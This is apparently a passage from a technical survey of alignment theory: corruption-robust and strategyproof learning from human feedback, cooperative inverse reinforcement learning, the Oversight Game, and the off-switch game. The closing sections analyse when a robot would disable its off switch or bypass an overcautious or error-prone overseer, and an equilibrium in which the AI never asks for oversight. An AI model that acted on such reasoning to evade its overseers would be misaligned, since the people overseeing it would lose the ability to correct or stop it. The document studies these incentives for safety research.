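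The second term, the penalty for dishonesty, is proportional to the number of flipped labels and depends more heavily on $\alpha$ than the first term does. If the designers care about the worst 1% of cases, the first term is 10 times larger than for the ordinary average, but the penalty is 100 times larger. A few false labels can distort the estimated reward of those rare cases, where each error is weighted up to $1/\alpha$ times as much. If the system must also learn how its actions affect the world, the bound has another term, which does not depend on $C$.

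The algorithm achieves this by limiting each label's influence. A label matters most when it concerns a combination of features the system has seldom seen, so the algorithm gives such comparisons less weight. It fixes the weight before the label arrives, so the adversary can't change the weight by lying. The damage from $C$ lies is at most $C$ times a known amount, and the algorithm widens its margin of error to allow for this, which requires an upper bound on $C$ in advance. Di and colleagues, whose weighting method Ni and Lai adapted, also consider the case where $C$ is unknown and use an estimate instead.

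### From a handful of lies to a constant share

To see how the penalty grows, take $\alpha = 1$ and measure regret in units of $d/\kappa$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is then $\sqrt{K} + C$. Dividing by $K$ gives the average regret per round:

| Flipped labels | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0105 | 0.0010 |
| 100 | 0.0200 | 0.0011 |
| 1% of all labels | 0.0200 | 0.0110 |
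| 10% of all labels | 0.1100 | 0.1010 |

A fixed number of dishonest labels has almost no effect on regret per round in a long enough run. But if a constant share of the labels is dishonest, regret per round levels off at about that share, and collecting more comparisons barely helps.

The factor $d/\kappa$ can also be large. It is about 50 with ten features, a logistic choice model and rewards between −1 and 1. If the hidden constants are near 1, the penalty then reaches the greatest possible regret, 2 per round, when only about 4% of the labels are false. Above that share, the guarantee places no useful limit on regret.

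No algorithm can eliminate the regret that dishonest feedback causes. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies $M$ sources of feedback whose answers may differ from an ideal rater's. For each source, the paper adds up the difference between its probability of preferring an attempt and the ideal rater's probability, over all $K$ rounds. If this total can be as high as $\omega$, then every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order $\sqrt{K/M}$ or $\omega$, whichever is larger. Using four independent raters per comparison instead of one can halve the first term but doesn't reduce the second. Roughly, an adversary can distort the feedback to make a bad policy look as good as the best one, and the learner can't tell them apart until the total distortion reaches $\omega$.

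Shi and colleagues also show that an algorithm that treats every label as honest can have regret of order $\omega\sqrt{K}$. With 10,000 rounds and $\omega = 5$, that is around 500, compared with a bound of around 100 for their own algorithm, even with a single rater (again ignoring constants).

These proofs let the adversary act arbitrarily within its budget, but they require *honest* people's mistakes to fit an assumed model, as the definition of $\omega$ shows. Suppose a well-meaning rater likes long answers, so their probability of choosing the longer one is always 10 percentage points too high. If every comparison pits a long answer against a short one, this rater uses up a budget of $0.1K$. In the worst case, this bias does as much damage as a liar who flips a tenth of the labels. Ni and Lai likewise assume that honest raters follow a known choice model, such as the Boltzmann formula,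 and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

Ni and Lai tested their algorithm on a small simulated task with four kinds of attack. With 20 flipped labels in 6,000 rounds, its average total regret was about 2,600 to 2,700, against 5,400 to 5,500 for a version that weighted all labels equally. An algorithm that assumed all the labels were honest sometimes did better than both, because it was less cautious. But with 80 flipped labels, 1.3% of the total, the true reward fell outside that algorithm's margin of error at some point in all ten trials. Designers who choose the algorithm with a guarantee may therefore get worse performance in ordinary use in exchange for protection against attacks that may never happen.

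In the first model, a fixed fraction of comparisons is altered, so some error remains however much data there is. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) study this error when several agents learn together. They look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies where no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. They measure error by adding up what each agent could still gain by such a change.

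If the data cover every relevant policy well, this error is almost proportional to $\varepsilon$. If they cover only an equilibrium and the cases where one agent departs from it, the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Cutting the share of altered data from 1% to 0.01% then reduces the bound only tenfold. Mandal and colleagues achieved the same rate for a single agent, so adding agents doesn't worsen the dependence on $\varepsilon$, although the error grows with their number. The algorithms for finding a Nash equilibrium need an impractical amount of computation, so Nika and colleagues add a faster one that finds a weaker kind of equilibrium, also with an error of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

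### Raters who lie to get their way

With strategic raters, the aim is instead to remove any incentive to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider $k$ raters with different reward functions and try to find the policy with the highest average reward across all of them. They call an algorithm *strategyproof* if no rater can expect a better result from lying than from answering honestly, whatever the other raters report.

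Standard methods fail this test even with two raters. Suppose Ann cares only about how brief a chatbot's answers are, and Ben only about how friendly they are. The developers can choose style A, which scores 0.5 for brevity and 0.5 for friendliness, or style B, which scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for friendliness. If both raters are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so A wins and Ann gets 0.5.

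Ann can do better by pretending to dislike friendliness as much as she likes brevity. Style A then appears to be worth $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ to her, so its total falls to 0.5. Style B's total stays at 0.75, so it wins. Ann's real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with these numbers, and a similar one for a method that maximizes the benefit of the worst-off rater.

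A single liar can do far more damage than this. In another of their examples, all the raters but one want the same thing, and one policy provides it. A second policy provides a tiny amount of what the last rater wants and a large amount of a feature nobody cares about. If the last rater claims to value that feature as highly as the algorithm allows, the algorithm chooses the second policy, and the average benefit falls almost to zero. This works only if the others' preferences are mild enough that one extreme claim outweighs all of them together.

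However, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, even with unlimited data, a strategyproof algorithm achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit, where $k$ is the number of raters. With ten raters, that is 10%. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting. If there are at least three options, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Strategyproof rules that involve chance can only mix these two types.

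Suppose ten colleagues are ordering one dish to share. Each has a different favourite that the other nine can't eat, and everyone's second choice is pizza, which they like almost as much. Pizza would satisfy all ten, but a rule based on one colleague's first choice would satisfy only that colleague. A rule limited to two dishes might leave out pizza.

### Rules that make exaggeration useless

One way around this result is to assume, as Kleine Buening and colleagues do, that the system can adjust every feature independently of the others, which Ann and Ben's developers could not do. Their algorithm estimates how much each rater values each feature and takes the median across raters. If five raters value friendliness at −2, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the median is 2. If the rater at 3 claimed 100 instead, the median would still be 2, but the average would rise from 1.6 to 21.

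If the algorithm knew exactly what each rater reported, raters would always do best by being honest. Because it has to estimate the reports from noisy comparisons, a rater can still gain slightly by lying. This gain shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons each rater judges, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

They also prove that the algorithm approaches the best average benefit as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. The proof relies on the median being close to the average, which isn't true of every population. If 30% of raters value a feature at 1 and 70% value it at −0.1, the average is 0.23 but the median is −0.1. The algorithm then removes a feature it should have added, however many raters there are. Using the median keeps a minority from overriding the majority by exaggerating, but it also ignores strong preferences that a minority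 really holds.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, deliberately ignore how strongly people hold their preferences. They treat each decision the system will face as a choice between two options, and let everyone vote on each decision separately. Only the direction of a vote counts, so nobody gains by exaggerating. They show that following one person chosen at random is also strategyproof. More generally, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it offers each person a menu that depends only on what the others reported, and then picks that person's favourite item from that menu. They assume that the rule receives each person's preferences directly, so they leave aside the estimation errors that give the raters in Kleine Buening and colleagues' work a small reason to lie.

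A designer could also accept some lying and limit how much anyone gains from it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a method that is not strategyproof but bounds how much a group can gain by misreporting. Each group cares only about how often the system produces its favourite answer, and its best strategy always includes naming that favourite truthfully.

### When most raters are wrong together

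Taking the majority or median rating is reliable only if most raters are right, or at least don't share the same bias. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) examines what happens when raters share a bias. Its main example is sycophantic raters, who approve of whatever the agent already tends to do. The paper models a rating as the sum of the true reward, a systematic bias and random noise.

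Suppose the bias makes a bad action look like the best one, when its true reward is $\Delta$ lower per step than the best action's. Any algorithm that learns well from the ratings will soon choose the bad action almost every time, and a better learner will only do so sooner. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that after $T$ steps the algorithm's true regret is at least $T\Delta$, minus a term that grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt{T}$.

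In one of Ghasemi and Crowley's simulations, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 20 while avoiding lava that costs 50. The grid also contains worthless "candy", which 80% of the raters score at +10. Agents that used the mean or the median of the ratings went for the candy. In a simpler task, they tried Dawid and Skene's standard method, which estimates each rater's reliability from how well they agree with the others. It worked best of all when 20% of the raters were biased, began to decline at 40% because the biased ratings were so extreme, and collapsed once biased raters were a majority.

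Their solution is to check the raters against a few facts that the designers trust, such as the penalty for stepping in lava. At each check, the agent multiplies a rater's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the size of the rater's error and $\eta$ sets how sharply errors reduce the weight. The sycophants rate the lava at −1 instead of −50, so $\ell = 49$. With $\eta = 0.5$, one check reduces their weight by a factor of more than ten billion, and the honest 20% then determine the reward. Like the safe place in Everitt and colleagues' theorem, this works because no dishonest rater controls the checks.

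The sycophants in this simulation are easy to catch because they lie about the lava as well as the candy. If they lied only about the candy, they would pass every check. The proof excludes this case by assuming that truthful raters agree with the trusted facts more than biased raters do, by a fixed margin. Ghasemi and Crowley also prove that liars who adapt to the checks must reduce their bias to about the level of the noise or lose their influence. But that theorem assumes the checks give an unbiased estimate of the whole true reward, which a rule about lava can't provide because it contains no information about candy.

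The method also needs some honest raters. When Ghasemi and Crowley made all the raters biased, the agent correctly distrusted all of them but did no better than an agent that averaged their ratings.

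## What does assuming a cooperative overseer make possible?

Guarantees against dishonest raters limit the damage those raters can do. If the overseer is cooperative, a theorist can aim higher and ask how well a human and an AI can do together when the human tries to help the AI understand what to do. The original model of this cooperation is *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. It builds on *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), in which a robot watches someone act and infers the reward function behind their behaviour.

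Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to align a robot. The first is that a robot that copies the reward function of a human who wants coffee in the morning will want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed goal of maximizing the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second is that IRL assumes the human does the task efficiently, as if unobserved, so it doesn't allow for the human acting differently to teach the robot.

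### One payoff that only the human knows

A CIRL game consists of:

- a set of states the world can be in;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a rule for how likely each next state is, given the current state and both actions;
- a set of possible values for $\theta$, which describes what the human wants;
- a single reward function, which depends on the state, both actions and $\theta$, and pays both players the same amount;
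- a probability distribution over the starting state and $\theta$, which both players know;
- a discount factor.

$\theta$ is drawn at random at the start, and only the human sees it. At each step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did.

Finding the best pair of policies for a team whose members know different things is usually extremely hard, because each member has to consider everything the others might have seen. In CIRL the only private information is $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator, who sees everything except $\theta$. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "make tomatoes if you want soup and bread if you want a sandwich". The human applies the rule, and the coordinator infers from the human's action which values of $\theta$ are still plausible.

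This turns the game into a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard problem in which a single agent acts without seeing part of the state. In a POMDP, the probabilities the agent assigns to the hidden part summarize everything useful in its history. So there is an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$. For example, a robot that is 80% sure the human wants soup doesn't need to remember which observations led to that belief.

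With three actions and six recipes, the coordinator still has to search through $3^6 = 729$ possible rules for the human at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this search by computing the human's best action separately for each $\theta$, once the robot has a planned reply to each human action. On a problem with three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11.

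### Why a good demonstration can teach badly

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers all values of $\theta$ equally likely. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

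Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so staples are worth slightly more. A human who thinks only about her own output will make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this behaviour learns only that $\theta$ is below one half. The average of the remaining values is 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human had made one of each, her output would have been worth only 1, but the robot would have inferred that she values both equally and made 50 of each, worth 50. The robot's output would have been worth 4.1 more, for a loss of 0.02 in her own.

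Making two paperclips leads to a total of $2\theta + 90\theta = 92\theta$, while making one of each leads to $1 + 50 = 51$. One of each is therefore better than two paperclips when $\theta$ is below $51/92$, or about 0.55, and by symmetry better than two of the other item when $\theta$ is above $41/92$, or about 0.45. Someone working in isolation would prefer two of the same item unless $\theta$ were exactly 0.5. If the human makes one of each across this wider range, the average $\theta$ is still 0.5, so the robot has no reason to change its reply, and the two policies are best responses to each other.

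The same thing happened in a simulation where a human steers a robot around a grid and the robot later has to navigate alone. An expert goes straight to the most valuable area and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. In an instructive demonstration, the human also visits the other valuable area. Over 500 random reward functions, robots learned more from the instructive demonstrations on every measure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption of expert behaviour, because a robot that makes this assumption gives them a reason to.

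### The human in CIRL makes no mistakes

The main results about the original assistance game concern an optimal pair of policies, and the human carries out her half perfectly. People often describe her as a well-meaning partner who errs at random, which is wrong for that game. The Boltzmann formula for such errors comes from earlier IRL methods, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat as variations on the isolated expert. They use it only in the algorithm that the robot runs in their grid simulation.

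Malik and colleagues added random error to the game two years later. Their method lets the human choose actions according to any formula, such as the Boltzmann formula, that bases the probabilities on how good each action is for the team, taking the robot's future replies into account. But the robot needs to know which formula the human follows, so the designers no longer have to assume that she is perfectly rational, but they do have to assume that their model of her mistakes is right.

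CIRL also assumes that both players follow the same plan. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor can pass if both step to their left or both step to their right, but they may still block each other even though both want to pass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this coordination problem to future work. They say that programming both players to follow a joint plan is "clearly infeasible in reality", though it might help in training people to be better teachers.

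### What happens when the robot has the wrong model

Malik and colleagues tested mismatched plans in a simulated kitchen. The human wants a particular recipe but can't tell the robot which, and on each turn she and the robot can each prepare one ingredient or wait. One version has two recipes: a sandwich, which takes one meat and two bread, and soup, which takes one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. The robot begins with meat. If the human cooks as though she were alone, she may start with bread for either recipe, which leaves the robot unsure. In the CIRL solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting makes no progress on the sandwich, but the robot can infer that she doesn't want soup, because she would have prepared tomatoes if she did.

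The main test used three ingredients and four recipes. It paired each of four kinds of human with robots trained to expect each kind. The human either taught or acted in isolation, and either made no errors or made random errors that followed the Boltzmann formula. The table shows how often each pair made the right recipe.

| Human's real behaviour | Robot expects teaching, no errors | Robot expects teaching, random errors | Robot expects isolation, no errors | Robot expects isolation, random errors |
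|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no errors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches, random errors | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Isolated, no errors | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Isolated, random errors | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The human's behaviour mattered much more than the robot's model of it. With an isolated human who made random errors, even a robot with a correct model made the right recipe only 48% of the time, because her actions contained so little information about what she wanted. A human who taught and made the same kind of errors succeeded 97% of the time with a matched robot. In the third row, the mismatched robot probably scored higher than the matched one (74% against 70%) by chance, since the matched robot is by construction the best partner for that human. Teaching had the same advantage in a follow-up with more kinds of human, including some who systematically preferred waiting.

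Malik and colleagues tested whether real people teach in a pilot study with 12 participants, most with a technical background. The robot that expected teaching did clearly better than the other robot with five possible recipes, but about the same with fewer. Ten participants preferred it. However, the researchers had told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught, so the study can't show whether people would teach without being prompted.

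Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that it is safer to assume people don't teach. Let $H_I$ be a human who acts in isolation and $R_I$ the best robot for that human. Let $H_T$ be a human who adapts to $R_I$ by teaching it, and $R_T$ the best robot for the teacher. If $U$ is the payoff they share, then

$$U(H_T, R_T) \ge U(H_T, R_I) \ge U(H_I, R_I) \ge U(H_I, R_T).$$

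The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is the best partner for the human it expects. The middle one holds because the teacher, by definition, does at least as well with $R_I$ as the isolated human does. So if the robot's model of the human is wrong, it is better for the robot to overlook some teaching than to assume the human is teaching when they aren't.

Milli and Dragan then used data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people moving around a grid of differently coloured tiles. Some participants only had to score points, while others also had to show a learner which colours were safe. The robot that expected people to act in isolation inferred the safe colours better from the first group and slightly, but not significantly, better from the second. Some of the people asked to teach may not have done so, since the model of people acting in isolation described 30%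 of them better. In simulations, this mixture reduced the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching to 90%, which explains only part of its poor performance. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's actions better didn't help either.

### Being right more often or being correctable

Assuming isolation has a drawback that average success rates can fail to reflect. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

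Suppose the robot initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the human wants A. If she places her block at the side, a robot that expects isolation assumes someone who wanted B would do this half the time. Its belief in A rises to $0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5) = 1/3$, so it still puts its own block on top and completes B. If she places her block on top, A becomes impossible. So she cannot get A, and the same holds for any initial belief in A below one third.

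A robot that expects the human to teach it takes a block placed at the side to mean shape A and a block placed on top to mean shape B. A human who understands this can get either shape, whatever the robot believed at first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution in games where each goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the human's reward. The proof applies in the limit where both players are perfectly rational.

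If people want A a fifth of the time, the robot that expects isolation builds the right shape in 80% of cases, whether or not the human teaches. The robot that expects teaching is right every time with a teacher but only 60% of the time with an isolated human, because it misreads half of those who want B. This matches Milli and Dragan's ranking. But Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that a robot that expects teaching responds more to what the human does, even if its model of her is inaccurate. This is an advantage for oversight because someone who gets the wrong shape can learn to signal differently next time, whereas no signal would work with the robot that expects isolation.

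### Learning a joint plan

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the human and the assistant have to find a joint plan by playing repeatedly. In each round the human sees a new preference $\theta$ and acts, the assistant responds after seeing only her action, and then both see the reward. The sequence of preferences can be anything, as long as it doesn't depend on what the players do. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are $10^{20}$ pairs of policies, too many to try.

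Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms whose expected total reward over $T$ rounds is at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall per round is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

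The assistant can use a general-purpose learning algorithm and needs to know only its own actions and the rewards. The human has to run an algorithm that plans for both players, then play her part of the plan while the assistant learns its own. The algorithm seldom changes the plan, so the assistant has time to learn it. If the two agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of her actions into policies for the assistant, the shortfall grows only as about $\sqrt{T}$. This solves the coordination problem without a central planner, but the guarantee depends on the human following a prescribed algorithm, which is a very strong assumption about a person, though it may suit software acting on a person's behalf.

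### A fixed human model in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) avoids the coordination problem by choosing a model of the human first and then training an assistant to be the best partner for it. The game is a simplified version of Minecraft, in which the human builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible blueprints, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake.

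A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because an assistant that doesn't know the blueprint mostly makes mistakes early in training. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might learn to stop the human from placing blocks so that it can place them itself. Sharing one reward between the assistant and the human removes that incentive. The researchers' own algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the blueprint and the human's next action, and uses both predictions to plan ahead.

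They compared eight human models with real players. One, a reward-maximizing model that approximates Boltzmann rationality, completed 79% of a house in three minutes when working alone, while people completed 25%. Another model only imitated recordings of five people. It predicted individual actions much better, but its small errors accumulated and it completed 9%. The model they chose combines imitation with planning and completed 26%.

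With this simulated human, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections, so when a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

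AssistanceZero assumes that the human has a definite blueprint in mind and behaves enough like the human model for the assistant's training to carry over. It doesn't assume that she plays optimally or follows the Boltzmann formula. The study with real players supports these assumptions for building houses, but no theorem establishes how much help a very different player would get.

### Cooperating over when to oversee

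*The Oversight Game* uses a shared payoff to model how an AI and a human decide when the human should check the AI's work, rather than how the AI learns what the human wants. At each step, an already trained AI has a proposed action and chooses whether to take it ("play") or ask. At the same time, the human chooses whether to trust the AI or oversee it. She can change the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and she oversees. This extends the off-switch game to a series of decisions.

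By the paper's main theorem, if the AI gains by playing instead of asking in some state, the human doesn't lose. The theorem assumes that a single function, the *potential*, works for both players. When either player alone changes policy, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's expected reward. The theorem also assumes that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked more often. So if the AI gains by playing, the potential must have risen, and the human's reward rises at least as much.

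The paper's experiments meet both assumptions with a shared reward, made up of a penalty for unsafe actions and small costs for asking and overseeing. In one experiment, an AI trained on a grid without lava has to cross the same grid after the researchers add some. The penalty for entering lava is 50, and asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each. Leaving out a small charge for each step, the shared reward when the next move leads into lava is:

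| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| AI asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Both players do best if the AI asks and the human oversees. But if the AI never asks, overseeing is a waste of effort, and if the human never oversees, asking is too. So it is also an equilibrium for the AI never to ask and the human never to oversee, even though the AI then walks into the lava. The paper proves that if safe pairs of policies exist, one of them needs the least oversight, and neither player can reduce that oversight alone without making the pair unsafe. This result doesn't rule out the bad equilibrium, so CIRL's coordination problem remains even with identical payoffs.

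In the experiment, both players began by intervening about half the time, so they had a chance to discover that asking and overseeing work together. They ended up intervening on 28% of steps and never entering lava. The simulated human did not know how to reach the goal and only replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. The overseer therefore has to recognize danger but doesn't have to be better at the task than the AI.

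The second experiment used tasks whose instructions left out important details, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer's choices were almost the same. However, the overseer was played by a language model that learned by trial and error from the same reward as the AI, whereas real overseers may have their own reasons for skipping a check.

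The paper allows the human's and the AI's rewards to differ a little. If each player's reward is within $\kappa$ of a common reward at every step, a change that benefits the AI can lower the human's total discounted reward by at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. With $\kappa = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that limit is 4, compared with a total of 100 for a player who receives a reward of 1 at every step.

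*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection to assistance games, that a person may not have a reward function to share. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure. In the office-supplies game, the robot considers every possible exchange rate between paperclips and staples. But there might be no exchange rate between someone's career and caring for a parent, and a robot that is uncertain only about $\theta$ would never consider that possibility.

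## Will an AI still defer to an overseer who makes mistakes?

An assistance game gives the robot a reason to defer to the human, because she knows what she wants and the robot doesn't. But if she sometimes gives the wrong instruction, a robot acting in her interest also has a reason to overrule her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this conflict to a single decision, in which the robot either waits for the human's approval or acts without it.

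### Act, wait or switch off

The robot has one action in mind, which would give the human a payoff of $U_a$. She knows this payoff, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's goal is to maximize her payoff, and it has three choices:

- It can *act* at once, for instance by disabling its off switch first. The payoff is $U_a$.
- It can *wait*, which means telling her what it intends to do and leaving the switch alone. She then either allows the action or switches the robot off.
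- It can *switch itself off*, for a payoff of 0.

Waiting is the game's version of *deference*, the choice to leave a decision to the overseer when the AI could act without her.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting then has an expected payoff of $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 10 = 4$. A perfect overseer would allow the action if it is good and switch the robot off if it is bad, so waiting for her has an expected payoff of $0.7 \times 10 = 7$. The robot therefore waits, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

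More generally, let $\pi(U_a)$ be the probability that the overseer allows an action worth $U_a$. The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its better alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U_a)\,U_a] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\, 0\}.$$

Theorem 1 of the paper covers a *rational* overseer, who allows the action unless its payoff is negative. With this overseer, $\Delta$ is never negative, whatever the robot believes, and it is positive if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. In the example, $\Delta = 7 - 4 = 3$, the loss the robot expects the overseer to prevent. For the same reason, a free and accurate second opinion can't make a patient's decisions worse on average.

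The robot's uncertainty matters as much as the overseer's judgement. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, it has nothing to learn from her, and even a 1% chance that she stops it by mistake reduces the value of waiting to 9.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of the payoff waits only if the overseer is rational. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that most real agents will treat their goals as settled in this way. It offers no theorem and acknowledges the rival view that training which rewards deference could make deference a stable habit. If the conjecture is right, engineers will have to build in uncertainty deliberately.

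### How many mistakes are too many?

Now let the overseer make the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

$$0.7\,(1-e) \times 10 - 0.3\,e \times 10 = 7 - 10e,$$

so the robot defers only if $e$ is below 0.3.

| Overseer | Error rate $e$ | Value of waiting | Value of acting | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 7 | 4 | Waits |
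| Careful | 10% | 6 | 4 | Waits |
| Borderline | 30% | 4 | 4 | Indifferent |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 2 | 4 | Acts |
| Always wrong | 100% | −3 | 4 | Acts |

The 30% threshold equals the robot's own error rate, since an action taken without asking turns out badly 30% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot defers exactly when the overseer errs less often than the robot would. A robot that was 95% sure of the action would defer only to someone who erred less than 5% of the time. Sometimes we want a robot not to defer to an error-prone overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

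A Boltzmann-rational overseer errs less when more is at stake. She chooses between a payoff of $U_a$ and a payoff of 0, so in the example her error rate is $1/(1 + \exp(10\beta))$. With $\beta = 0.08$ this is 31%, and the robot acts without her. If the payoffs were +20 and −20, the same overseer would err only 17% of the time, and the robot would wait. The model therefore predicts more deference when decisions matter more, which helps safety only if real people also become more accurate as the stakes rise.

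Theorem 2 gives a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about $U_a$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'$ is the slope of the overseer's policy, meaning how fast her probability of allowing the action rises as its payoff rises, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages this slope over the robot's belief. $C$ is the event that she corrects the robot, either by stopping an action it expected to be good or allowing one it expected to be bad. The first term is the value of the information in her decision. The second term is what the robot would lose if something unrelated to the payoff, such as lightning, triggered its off switch.

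A normally distributed belief with the same mean and variance as the example has $\mu = 4$ and $\sigma^2 = 84$. With a perfect overseer, the first term is about 3.3 and the second about 1.3, so $\Delta$ is about 2. If she decides by coin toss instead, the slope is zero and $\Delta = -4 \times 0.5 = -2$. If the slope is negative on average, because she stops better actions more often than worse ones, the robot never waits.

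Making the robot very unsure of everything, as the formula might suggest, can make it less useful. Suppose designers program the robot to believe that the action is equally likely to be good or bad, when the true chance of a good outcome is still 70%. The robot will defer to anyone who errs less than half the time. With an overseer who errs 40% of the time, it defers and earns 3 on average, whereas acting would earn 4. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from exaggerating that uncertainty grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

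*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) does not assume that the robot's belief is normally distributed or that the overseer's errors follow a Boltzmann model. It allows any belief and lets the overseer's error rate depend on whether the action is good or bad. Let $e_1$ be the chance that she blocks a good action and $e_2$ the chance that she allows a bad one. In the example, waiting is worth $7(1 - e_1) - 3e_2$, so the robot defers if $7e_1 + 3e_2$ is less than 3.

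The robot's incentive to disable the switch comes from overcautious overseers. Deferring to an overseer who never allows a bad action but blocks half of the good ones is worth $3.5$ to the robot, while acting alone is worth $4$, so it bypasses her. Deferring to an overseer who approves everything is also worth exactly $4$, so the robot has no reason to bypass her, but this oversight gives the human no protection.

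Wängberg and colleagues model an overseer who makes mistakes as a rational person who, with some probability, wants the opposite of what is good for her. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) call this unrealistic in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. It is unrealistic as psychology, but that doesn't affect the numbers, because someone with only two options can err only by picking the worse one.

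Adding a second robot can change the pattern. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* models two robots that can each ask the human for supervision. They are unsure whether they are playing a game where each has one best move or one like rock-paper-scissors. For some combinations of beliefs, a robot asks for supervision more often as the human becomes less reliable.

### Planning for the worst overseer

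Suppose the robot knows nothing about the overseer and picks the option whose expected payoff is highest with the worst possible overseer. That overseer blocks the action when it is good and allows it when it is bad, so waiting guarantees only −3, while acting guarantees 4. Waiting is also worse under every other belief about the action, unless the action is certain to make no difference, because its value with the worst overseer is $\mathbb{E}[\min(U_a, 0)]$, which is less than the better of acting and switching off.

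This is consistent with Orseau and Armstrong's theorem on safe interruptibility, which holds for every human, because their agent learns the same values whatever the pattern of button presses and doesn't evaluate whether a press was wise. In the off-switch game, the robot decides whether to leave the switch working by estimating how good the overseer's decisions are, so assuming that she decides badly gives it a reason to disobey.

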